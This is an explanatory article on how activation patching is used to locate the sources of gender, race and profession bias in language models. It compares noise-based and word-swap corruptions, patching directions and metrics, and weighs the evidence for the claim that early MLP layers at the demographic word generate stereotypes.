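# Choosing corruptions, counterfactual prompts and metrics when activation patching is used to trace social bias in language models

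## Activation patching and how it is applied to stereotyped completions

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a language model cause a particular output. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies one internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the copied value carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the output.

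Activation patching is well suited to studying stereotyped completions. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", a language model may assign "she" a far higher probability than "he", though nothing in the prompt states the nurse's gender. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) used such prompts to look for the parts of GPT-2 that transmit this preference. Later studies covered other models and other kinds of bias, and several of them point to the early MLP layers at the word "nurse" itself. That finding could reflect how the models work or how the experimenters set up the comparison.

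### From a prompt to the next word

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The nurse said that" is four tokens in GPT-2, while a rarer job title may be split into several. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. GPT-2 adds a second vector to the embedding to encode the token's position in the prompt.

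From then on, each position has its own vector, called its hidden state, which a stack of blocks updates one after another. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 blocks and the largest has 48. Researchers usually call a block a layer and count up from the input, so "early", "lower" and "bottom" layers are all those nearest the input.

Each block makes two additions to the hidden state. In the notation of Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the hidden state at position $j$ after block $l$ is

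$$h_j^l = h_j^{l-1} + a_j^l + m_j^l$$

where $a_j^l$ is the output of the block's attention layer and $m_j^l$ the output of its MLP layer. The attention layer gathers information from position $j$ and the positions before it. No other part of the model moves information between positions. The MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) works on position $j$ alone: it multiplies the vector there by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix.

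Because information never flows backwards from later tokens, only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the model computes its next word there. It turns the final hidden state at that position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

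$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, and the logit difference is $z_{she} - z_{he} = \ln(p_{she}/p_{he})$. This difference is positive when "she" is more likely, negative when "he" is more likely, and zero when they are equally likely.

In "The nurse said that", the model predicts the next word at "that", two positions after "nurse". An MLP layer at "nurse" can therefore affect the prediction only if later attention layers carry its output to "that".

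### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

The standard procedure, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out, needs three runs of the model. With the nurse prompt it goes like this:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model "The nurse said that" and stores the activations, meaning the outputs of the components under study.
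2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter gives it "The man said that" and records the output. ("Corrupted" is only a label. There is nothing wrong with the sentence.)
3. In the patched run, the model again receives "The man said that", but the experimenter overwrites one activation, say the output of a single MLP layer at "man", with the value stored from "nurse". Every later step of the computation then proceeds from the altered value.

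Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of the model with a number in each cell. One such number can be calculated from the probabilities in Vig and colleagues' worked example for these two prompts, together with an invented value for the patched run.

| Run | Prompt | P("she") | P("he") | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The nurse said that | 22.4% | 3.1% | 1.98 |
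| Corrupted | The man said that | 2.4% | 31.5% | −2.57 |
| Patched | The man said that, with one activation from "nurse" | – | – | 0.20 (invented) |

The total effect is the distance between the clean and the corrupted run: 1.98 + 2.57 = 4.55. The indirect effect of the patched component is the distance it moves the output from the corrupted run, 0.20 + 2.57 = 2.77. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the normalised indirect effect:

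$$\frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}} = \frac{0.20 + 2.57}{4.55} = 0.61$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Here the model initially favoured "he" by about 13 to 1 and now favours "she" by about 1.2 to 1, on a prompt whose subject is a man. Vig and colleagues also define a direct effect, measured by changing the prompt while holding the component at its old value. This captures every effect of the change that bypasses the component.

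A patch changes the input of every component downstream of it, so this layer's score of 0.61 includes the effect of whatever those components do with the new value. Two layers in a chain can each score 0.61, and the scores across a model need not add up to 1, so the score does not mean that 61% of the stereotype is located in this layer.

Some values in the map can be known without running the model. Patching at "The" changes nothing, because the word comes before the swap and its activations are identical in both runs. Replacing the embedding at "man" with the embedding of "nurse" recreates the clean prompt, so the effect is exactly 1. Patching the hidden state at "that" after the last block also gives exactly 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. A map of hidden states for a one-word swap will therefore always show strong effects at the demographic word (the word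 that names or implies a group) in the earliest layers and at the last word in the latest layers. Only the effects in between can reveal something new about the model. The separate outputs of the MLP layers don't have to follow this pattern, so claims about them are more informative than claims about hidden states.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of a model activation patching can locate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing it with an Italian translation would locate the parts that register the sentence's language, while replacing it with "The Louvre is in" would locate those that deal with the landmark and its city. Patching misses components that treat the original and corrupted prompts alike, however important they are to the answer.

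Comparing "nurse" with "man" in this way removes the effect of whatever makes a pronoun likely after "said that". The two words still differ in more than gender, since "nurse" names a job and only suggests a gender, while "man" states a gender and names no job. Continuing "The man said that" with "he" is ordinary grammar, so part of the 4.55 comes from a correct inference about men and not from a stereotype about nurses. A component that scores well on this pair might handle either the inference or the stereotype.

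Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, resample ablation, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. They advise against "causal tracing" because some authors use it only for the version that corrupts the prompt with random noise. Patching differs from plain ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to an average instead of taking it from another run.

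Some work on debiasing uses the name for something else entirely. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, compute a "bias direction" from the differences between hidden states for pairs such as "He is" and "She is". They then subtract from each hidden state $h$ its component along that direction $v$:

$$h_{debiased} = h - \alpha \, \mathrm{proj}_v(h), \qquad \alpha = 1$$

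The experimenters apply this procedure in the last five layers of each model and call it activation patching. They do not copy any values from one run to another, and they pick the layers in advance. The procedure can change a model's bias scores, but it gives no evidence about where in the model the bias arises.

### Denoising and noising

The patched run above is an example of denoising, which puts clean activations into the corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run. For example, the experimenter runs "The nurse said that" and overwrites one activation with its value from "The man said that". Neither method requires random noise, and both work with swapped words. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain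 it.

Suppose that noising the MLP layer from the worked example lowers the logit difference from 1.98 to 1.10, another invented figure. The normalised effect is then (1.98 − 1.10) / 4.55 = 0.19, against 0.61 for denoising. The two effects can differ this much because patching the clean value into the sentence about a man shifts the output well towards "she", while replacing that value in the sentence about the nurse leaves most of the preference for "she" intact. Other parts of the model presumably carry the same information.

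Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the logic with two toy circuits. In the first, the output appears only if components A and B both have their clean values. Denoising either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so an experimenter who only denoises will conclude that neither matters. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, which shows that both matter. In the second circuit, a clean value in either A or B is enough to produce the output. Denoising either one therefore restores the output and identifies both components, while noising only one has no effect because the other still produces the output.

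Trained models contain this second kind of redundancy. Researchers have found backup attention heads (a head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer) that become active when an experimenter disrupts the head that normally performs the task. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss, so noising would show less than a third of the disrupted head's contribution.

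Denoising can also mislead about where a behaviour originates. A component in a late layer receives the output of everything before it, so its clean value already contains the results of all the earlier clean computation. Restoring that value can restore the behaviour even if the decisive step took place many layers earlier. Showing that a component is sufficient to restore a stereotype is therefore weak evidence that the stereotype originates there, unless the experimenter also shows that restoring earlier components doesn't have the same effect.

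The bias studies patch in different directions. Vig and colleagues keep the nurse prompt and insert values from the man prompt, which is noising. Cai and colleagues add random noise to the input and restore clean values, which is denoising. When the two studies identify the same location, they have used different tests to find it.

### The test materials

Four kinds of test sentence recur in this literature.

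- Profession templates are short frames such as "The ___ said that", which Vig and colleagues filled with job titles, combining 17 frames with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts.
- WinoBias consists of sentences with two occupations and an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" takes "she" to be the nurse and "was screaming" takes her to be the farmer.
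- StereoSet offers a context with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless completion, for instance "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft", "determined" and "fish", and it covers gender, race, religion and profession.
- CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, across nine types of bias.

Profession templates don't measure quite the same thing as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. With a profession template, the model produces one pronoun, so the logit difference applies directly. With StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the experimenter compares the probabilities of whole sentences, and the stereotyped word can come from anywhere in the vocabulary. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu et al., 2025), for example, uses the absolute difference between the average log probabilities of the stereotyped and the anti-stereotyped sentence. That measure reflects how common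 "soft" and "determined" are in general as well as what the model associates with girls. It also loses the sign, so a patch that reversed a stereotyped preference without changing its strength would appear to leave the bias unchanged.

### The early-MLP claim and the choices behind it

The claim at issue is that early MLP layers, acting at the demographic word, produce the stereotype. Cai and colleagues state it most plainly, concluding from experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, that "the bottom MLP generates gender bias". On their account, the early MLP layers add gendered information to the hidden state at the occupation word, and attention layers near the top pick it up at the end of the sentence, where it influences the choice of pronoun. They then acted on this claim by editing the weights of the MLP layers to reduce the bias.

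Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using StereoSet sentences about gender and race. In GPT-2 medium, they found that MLPs had much more influence than attention in roughly the first six of 24 layers for gender and the first eleven for race. More recently, Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied how models respond to prompts written in a style more common among women, with more hedges and tag questions. They report that a small Llama model also encodes these features in its early layers.

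Other methods give different results. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The probes in *Fairness Mediator* (2025) recovered stereotype associations best from middle and deep MLP layers; for physical appearance, the nine best of 32 layers were all between 19 and 30. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate quickly what a patch would do. In three models of eight to nine billion parameters, the probes did best in the middle layers, but the estimated influence on the answer peaked at the last layer.

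These results do not refute the early-MLP claim. A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. The attribution scores of Tumurchuluun and colleagues apply to the whole hidden state, which includes the contributions of all earlier layers, rather than to each MLP layer's output alone. However, the results do rule out the simpler version of the claim, that a stereotype has a single location that any method would find.

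How much weight the patching results can bear depends on decisions that the experimenters made before they ran anything. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a patching study of how models read program code, names the choice of prompts, the type of corruption, the size of the patched unit and the metric as things on which results depend. For stereotyped completions the list comes out as follows:

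- **Corruption.** The experimenter can add random noise to the embeddings or swap one word for another. Noise involves a further choice of where to put it: Cai and colleagues describe adding it to every token of the sentence, Xu and colleagues only to the demographic words.
- **Counterfactual word.** "Nurse" can become "man", but also "person" or another job title, and each swap isolates a different contrast.
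- **Direction.** Denoising and noising can rank the same components differently.
- **Metric.** Vig and colleagues divide the probability of one pronoun by that of the other, while Cai and colleagues subtract one from the other and drop the sign.
- **Position and component.** A patch can target the demographic word, the last word or any other, and it can replace a full hidden state, an attention or MLP output, or a handful of individual neurons.
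- **Number of layers.** Cai and colleagues replaced the output of ten adjacent MLP layers at a time, because a single one had so little influence.
- **Sentences and models.** Most of the evidence comes from English sentences and from GPT-2 or models of its generation.

On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but it almost disappeared when they swapped words instead. They also note that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so a high score there may have nothing to do with gender or race.

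Even the agreement between studies does little to test the early-MLP claim. Vig and colleagues used word swaps, patched in the noising direction and chose a different metric from Cai and colleagues, and they also found the strongest effects at the bottom of the model, in the embeddings and the first layer. But the neurons they patched were entries of the hidden state at the profession word. Because only that word changed between the two prompts, the earliest hidden states at its position must carry nearly the whole difference between them.

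## Studies that add noise to the demographic word

The two studies that most directly support the early-MLP claim, by Cai and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, corrupted their prompts with random noise. Noise works on any word, whereas a word swap needs a second word that fits the sentence and has the same number of tokens. For a nationality or a religion, that second word is hard to choose because every other country or faith has stereotypes of its own. But it's unclear how much information about the original word the noised prompt still contains, and so what exactly the difference between the two runs measures.

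### The recipe

This method comes from research on how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly. In the clean run, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0%. For the corrupted run, they added noise only to the embeddings of the tokens in the subject's name, here "Space Needle". Over ten samples of noise, the average probability of the correct answer fell to 8.47%. They then denoised by restoring one hidden state at a time to its value from the clean run.

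The noise is Gaussian, and every entry of the embedding gets its own random draw:

$$\tilde{h}_i^0 = h_i^0 + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, (3\sigma)^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Noise with standard deviation $3\sigma$ has nine times the variance of the embeddings, so about nine tenths of the variance in the corrupted vector comes from the noise and one tenth from the original word.

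The total effect in this experiment was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the best single hidden state, at layer 15 of 48 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten adjacent ones together. At the same token, the best run of MLP layers recovered 6.6 points and the best run of attention layers recovered 1.6.

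The factor of three is a compromise between too little noise and too much. When Meng and colleagues tried noise at one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly tell the components apart. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, varied the factor on prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and tracked the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Some of the stereotype remained when the factor was below three. They warn that higher values could also remove the information that the subject is a person, leaving the model little reason to predict any of these pronouns.

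The distribution of the noise seems to matter less than its size. Meng and colleagues also tried uniform noise and Gaussian noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Both gave smaller total effects that were still large enough for tracing.

### Which tokens get the noise

Four studies have applied the recipe to stereotypes. The newest, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers four families of small open models: OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI), Qwen2.5 (Alibaba), Llama 3.2 (Meta) and Pythia (EleutherAI). All four studies set the noise to three times a standard deviation, but they compute that standard deviation from different sets of words and add the noise to different tokens.

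| Study | Models | Sentences | Tokens with noise | Standard deviation taken from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | 1,000 sentences about occupations | All | Token embeddings |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 500 from StereoSet (gender, race) | Demographic words | Subjects of 1,000 factual prompts |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA 7B to 65B | Profession templates | Profession | Professions |
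| Yahia and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 1B | StereoSet (gender, race, profession) | Demographic words | Subjects of 1,209 factual prompts |

The difference in the fourth column matters most. One example prompt from Cai and colleagues is "The nurse is crying because". If every token gets noise, the model loses the cue from "because" that a pronoun should come next. The probabilities of "he" and "she" can then both fall towards zero, which shrinks the gap between them even if the model still has some information about the nurse's gender. Cai and colleagues report total effects of 0.229 for GPT-2 XL and 0.354 for GPT-J, so the noise reduced the gap by an average of 23 and 35 percentage points. Some of that reduction may come from noise on words other than the demographic one.

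Noise on every token also makes it hard to compare effects at "nurse" with effects at "because". The last hidden state at "because" holds the finished prediction, so restoring it brings back both the pronoun and its gender. Restoring an activation at "nurse" brings back only information about the nurse, and the model still has to predict a pronoun from a noisy "because". An effect at the occupation word is therefore harder to obtain in this design than in the other three, and we can learn little by comparing its size with theirs.

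The other three studies leave the rest of the sentence intact, so their total effects depend only on the demographic word. Xu and colleagues found these words by matching each sentence against lists of gender and race terms from Wikidata. Yahia and colleagues added noise to every occurrence of the word in the sentence. Both studies set the size of the noise using the subjects of factual prompts, which are mostly names of people, places and products. If the embeddings of common words such as "girls" vary less or more than those of names, the noise is stronger or weaker than the factor of three suggests.

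### Early layers at the demographic word, late layers at the end

Cai and colleagues found two regions with strong effects in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One was in the bottom layers at the last token of the occupation, where the MLP layers had the larger effects. The other was in the top layers at the last token of the prompt, where attention had the larger effects. The pattern was sharper in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, some much higher MLP layers, such as layer 35 of 48, also contributed.

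Xu and colleagues obtained similar traces. At the demographic word in GPT-2 medium, the effect of the MLP layers on gender sentences peaked at layer 5 (counting from 0), while the effect of attention hardly varied from layer to layer. At the token just before the stereotyped word, the effect came from the upper layers.

Results on facts suggest that noise doesn't always make the lowest layers look important, even though they receive it first. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found the largest MLP effect in a run of layers centred on layer 17, well above the bottom, while Cai and colleagues found it at the bottom of the same model. The two studies added noise to different tokens and measured different outputs, so the comparison isn't clean, but it does suggest that the location of the largest effect depends on the task as well as the method.

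To check that the MLP layers were responsible, Cai and colleagues repeated an experiment that Meng and colleagues had devised for facts. They again restored a hidden state to its clean value, but held the MLP layers at their outputs from the corrupted run. The clean state could still pass up through the blocks, and attention could carry it to later tokens, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs.

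Under this constraint, restoring the bottom layers no longer affected gender bias, while restoring the top layers worked about as well as before. Cai and colleagues base their claim about the bottom MLP layers on this result. It does show that a clean early state, such as one containing the word "nurse", needs the MLP layers above it to influence the choice of pronoun.

It is less clear that this processing is specific to gender. Meng and colleagues saw the same loss in the lowest layers when the task was to name a city or a company. Perhaps the early MLP layers turn the embedding of almost any word into a representation that later layers can use, and gender is one of many things it contains. The frozen layers also keep adding outputs computed from noise, which could damage a clean state by itself. That is probably not the whole explanation, since Meng and colleagues found no similar loss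 when they froze the attention layers instead.

### Separating stereotypes from factual gender

A trace can show that a layer handles stereotypes in particular only if the experiment separates stereotypes from gender in general. Limisiewicz and colleagues separated them by using a list of words that human annotators had rated on two scales, each running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The factual score $x_f$ measures whether a word is gendered by definition, as "king" is. The stereotypical score $x_s$ measures which gender people associate with the word. "Lifeguard", for example, has a factual score of 0 and a stereotypical score of 0.6.

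For each prompt, they measured $y = P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})$ and then fitted a linear regression across all prompts:

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

The coefficient $a_s$ measures how strongly the stereotype affects the pronoun, and $a_f$ how strongly the factual gender does. The intercept $b$ is the model's preference for "he" whatever the profession. For LLaMA 7B, $a_s$ was 0.235, $a_f$ was 0.320 and $b$ was 0.072. The regression predicts a gap of 0.6 × 0.235 + 0.072 = 0.21 in favour of "he" for a lifeguard. For the example prompt "The lifeguard laughed because", the model gave "he" a probability of 26% and "she" 11%, a gap of 0.15. The regression explains about half of the variation between prompts.

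For the trace, they added noise to the profession, restored the output of one MLP layer at one position, and refitted the regression to the new probabilities. They repeated this for every layer and position to map stereotypes and factual gender separately. Unlike Cai and colleagues, they restored only one MLP layer at a time.

In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, the maps showed one region in layers 0 to 5 at the profession and another in layers 18 to 25 at the last token. Larger LLaMA models had a similar pattern, with one region in roughly the first 15 layers and another about two thirds to nine tenths of the way up. The coefficients were slightly negative in the very last layers, so these MLP layers seem to weakly counteract the bias.

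The early MLP region appears in the trace, but the paper's summary mentions only the second region, describing "mid-upper" MLP layers as the ones most prone to convey bias. Limisiewicz and colleagues set the early region aside because they wanted to remove stereotypes while preserving factual gender, such as a king being a man, and the mid-upper layers appeared to carry less information about factual gender. They also expected changes to those layers to carry over better to professions they had not used. The follow-up, *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), kept the same choice of layers for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

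If the early MLP layers carry factual gender as well as stereotypes, an effect at "nurse" in those layers may come from a general lookup of what a word implies about gender, which "king" would also go through. On this reading, "the early MLP layers generate gender bias" is too narrow a description, because they supply gender information, some of it correct and some of it stereotyped.

A high score in the mid-upper region, like any denoising result in later layers, doesn't show that the stereotype starts there. But the result complicates the account of Cai and colleagues, in which attention alone performs the last step. Layer 35 of GPT-2 XL, which also stood out in their trace, is at about the same relative depth.

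### One protocol in four model families

The three earlier studies used different models, sentences and measurements, so they cannot show how much the results depend on the model. Yahia and colleagues varied only the model. They took pairs of StereoSet sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", added noise to "Italy", and averaged over ten samples of noise. They used the same metric as Xu and colleagues, the difference in average log probability per token, but kept its sign.

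The table gives the normalised indirect effects for gender in the base models (before instruction tuning) when activations are restored at the demographic word. The first column is for restoring the hidden state after the first block. The other two are for restoring a group of adjacent MLP or attention layers centred on the first layer. Since there are no layers below the first, the group consists of the first three layers, or the first four in Qwen2.5.

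| Base model | Hidden state | MLP layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The hidden states at the demographic word score about the same in all four models, as expected this early in the network. The score falls short of 1 partly because attention in the first block has already passed some of the noise on to later tokens. Yahia and colleagues also restored only one token at a time, so when a demographic word has several tokens, the others stay noisy.

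In the MLP and attention columns, Llama 3.2 and Pythia fit the early-MLP claim well because the first few MLP layers recover most of the effect and attention recovers very little. In Qwen2.5, the attention layers recover as much as the MLP layers. The two scores add up to 1.53, so they must overlap. Attention at a token can read that token's own embedding, so restoring the attention output may give the MLP layers above it enough clean information to function as usual. This trace gives no reason to single out the MLP layers in Qwen2.5.

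OLMo 2 doesn't fit the claim, at least in its first three layers. The 95% confidence interval for its MLP score is 0.10 to 0.18, compared with 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen2.5, so chance can't explain the gap. The gap extends beyond gender to race and profession, where the early MLP layers recover 0.11 of the effect in OLMo 2 and between 0.43 and 0.76 in the other three models.

OLMo 2's low score may arise because the relevant MLP layers lie slightly above the group that the table covers, rather than because the model handles stereotypes differently. The peak that Xu and colleagues found at layer 5 of 24 would correspond to about layer 3 in a 16-layer model, just outside that group.

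The other explanation is that restoring an MLP output leaves too much noise in the hidden state. Each block adds its outputs to that state, so the noisy embedding stays in place unless the whole state is restored. If the embedding is large compared with what the MLP layers add, the remaining noise could outweigh a clean MLP output. The embeddings in OLMo 2 vary far more than those in the other models. The factor of three gave noise with a standard deviation of 0.492, against 0.065 to 0.081 elsewhere. The explanation holds only if OLMo 2's MLP outputs are not larger to the same degree.

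Instruction tuning changed little in the three families with a tuned version, where the hidden-state curves before and after tuning differed by at most 0.17 at any layer. Yahia and colleagues also copied clean activations from the base model into the tuned one and vice versa. At the demographic word in the first layer, the copied activations restored the preference to within 0.024 of the level reached with the model's own activations. The contrast between OLMo 2 and the rest must therefore come from the architecture or from earlier training.

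### How much of the preference the noise removes

A normalised score doesn't show how much of the preference the noise removed. Yahia and colleagues report the preference in the clean run and the total effect (their "effect gap"). Dividing the total effect by the clean-run preference gives the share that the noise removed.

| Base model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.096 of 0.241 (40%) | 0.070 of 0.130 (54%) | 0.101 of 0.198 (51%) |
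| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.103 of 0.236 (44%) | 0.085 of 0.115 (74%) | 0.091 of 0.180 (51%) |
| Pythia 1B | 0.052 of 0.180 (29%) | 0.063 of 0.111 (57%) | 0.042 of 0.140 (30%) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.115 of 0.250 (46%) | 0.095 of 0.112 (85%) | 0.084 of 0.175 (48%) |

For gender, more than half of the preference remains in every model after noise is added. In a ten-token sentence, the clean value of 0.241 for OLMo 2 would make the stereotyped version about 11 times as likely as the other, and after noise it would still be about four times as likely. By comparison, adding noise to the subject removed 69% of the probability of the correct answer in the factual experiments of Meng and colleagues.

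Any bias toward one target word that remains after adding noise could reflect a general preference for the more common word. Without information about which country the sentence is about, a model may still assign "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent". StereoSet counts this as a preference for the stereotype, although it has nothing to do with Italians.

The remainder might also come from other clues in the sentence. If a sentence about a schoolgirl later mentions "her" hair, adding noise to "schoolgirl" doesn't change the pronoun, so the model can still infer the gender from it.

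The noise also might not fully hide the word. These embeddings have between 1,500 and 2,100 dimensions, and independent noise largely averages out over so many. A classifier that knew every embedding in the vocabulary could still identify the word almost perfectly, even with three times as much noise as signal. A language model never had to learn to do this during training, but its layers may recover some of the information anyway.

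The figures suggest that the preference left after subtracting the total effect from the clean preference comes from the sentences. For gender, this remainder is 0.145, 0.133, 0.128 and 0.135 in the four models, in the order of the table. For profession, it is 0.097, 0.089, 0.098 and 0.091. Within each category the remainders are nearly the same across models, although the total effects differ by a factor of more than two. A preference for common words, or clues elsewhere in the sentence, would produce this pattern, because all four models read the same sentences. If the noise were failing to hide the word, the remainder would more likely vary with the model. For race it does vary, from 0.017 in Qwen2.5 to 0.060 in OLMo 2, so the argument is weaker there.

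How to read the traces depends on which explanation is right. In Qwen2.5, the early MLP layers recover 0.75 of the total effect for gender, which is about a third of the clean preference. In OLMo 2, the 0.14 is about 6% of the clean preference. If the preference that remains after the noise is a general preference for certain words, these lower figures don't matter, because the noise removed everything that depended on the demographic word. StereoSet would then overstate the bias, and the trace would be sound. If the remaining preference comes from other clues about gender, noise on one word cannot trace part of the stereotype.

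The same uncertainty applies to the study by Xu and colleagues, which used sentences from the same benchmark. They assume that adding noise to the demographic words removes the bias associations from everything the model computes afterwards. The noise did nothing like this for gender in the four newer models. The total effects reported by Cai and colleagues don't settle the question for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J either, because calculating the share of the gap that noise removes also requires the clean gap.

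The profession templates of Limisiewicz and colleagues largely avoid the problem. Every prompt offers the same two answers, "he" and "she", so a general preference for one of them goes into the intercept $b$, and the coefficient for stereotypes reflects only differences between professions. In StereoSet, each pair of sentences has its own two target words, so an experimenter would have to measure the general preference separately for each pair, for instance by replacing "Italy" with several other countries and checking whether the model still prefers "lazy".

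## Studies that swap one word for another

Swapping one word for another removes the main uncertainty of adding noise, which is how much of the original word survives. Both prompts are ordinary sentences, and the experimenter knows exactly where they differ. Choosing the second word is the hard part, because hardly any two words differ only in gender or only in race. Patching picks up every difference that affects the answer, including differences unrelated to the stereotype.

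| Swap | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Profession to gendered noun | "nurse" to "man" | The job disappears, and the new word has a gender by definition |
| Profession to neutral noun | "nurse" to "person" | The job disappears |
| Profession to profession | "doctor" to "nanny" | Everything else that people associate with the two jobs |
| Pronoun to pronoun | "she" to "he" | The grammar, and possibly which person the pronoun refers to |
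| Gendered word to neutral word | "women" to "you" | How well the word matches the rest of the text |
| First name to first name | "Nancy" to "Nichelle" | Race, class, age, how common the name is, and often the number of tokens |

### From "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues brought word swaps into the study of bias. They adapted a method from medical statistics that can separate a drug's direct effect from, for example, the effect of aspirin that patients take because the drug gives them headaches. In their version, a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

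In the profession prompts, they replaced jobs associated with women with "man", and jobs associated with men with "woman". They kept only jobs that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token, so the two prompts line up token by token. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress" or "monk", from the total effect.

However, the replacement words have a gender by definition too, and in the nurse example this may account for more than half of the total effect. If a word without gender would leave the two pronouns equally likely, 1.98 of the 4.55 comes from the stereotype about nurses and 2.57 from the meaning of "man".

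Later researchers kept the swap partly because it has a large effect. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, chose "man" and "woman" to maximise the change in the pronoun, which makes the important components easier to find. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on tracing circuits (sets of components that perform a task together), uses the same contrast and describes it as "isolating the contribution of the occupation itself". This overstates what the contrast isolates, because the effect also includes the contribution of "man".

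To compare layers, Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the profession word and looked at the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest effects. In every size of GPT-2, these effects were strongest in the embeddings and the first layer, then dropped sharply and rose a little in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of these came from the embeddings and the first layer.

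Any one-word swap produces a strong effect in the first layers, and the effect must fade by the last layer, where activations at the swapped word's position can no longer influence the prediction. The rise in the middle layers is more informative because the experimental design does not guarantee it, and it did not appear in a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

The sharp drop after the embeddings also seems particular to GPT-2. Vig and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other models, including BERT, and none had quite the same pattern. In most, the effect declined gradually, but in Transformer-XL it grew over the first third of the layers. The researchers had no convincing explanation for the differences.

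None of this tests the role of MLP layers in particular, because the neurons belonged to the hidden state, to which attention contributes too.

### From "she" to "he"

In their second experiment, Vig and colleagues replaced the final "she" with "he" in WinoBias prompts, such as the one about the nurse and the farmer. They measured how much more likely "was screaming" became relative to "was caring". This time they patched attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to an attention head's output, and only those from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

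The strongest effects in GPT-2 small now came from the middle of the model. Replacing the weights of 10 heads matched the effect of replacing those of all 144, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. One head in layer 5 attended to the occupation that the stereotype links to the pronoun, another in layer 5 attended to the words after that occupation, and one in layer 4 attended to the other occupation. Winogender, a related set of sentences with one occupation and one other participant, showed a similar concentration of effects.

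Within the same study, one experiment points to the bottom layers of GPT-2 small and the other to the middle layers, so the question of where gender bias is located has no single answer even within this model. These results don't show that the choice of swap caused the difference, because the two experiments also patched different components at different positions, used different sentences and scored different answers.

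The pronoun swap could not have revealed an effect in the early layers at "nurse", because that word comes before the pronoun. Patching there changes nothing, however heavily the model relies on gender information that the early MLP layers add. The middle-layer result is therefore not evidence against the early-MLP claim.

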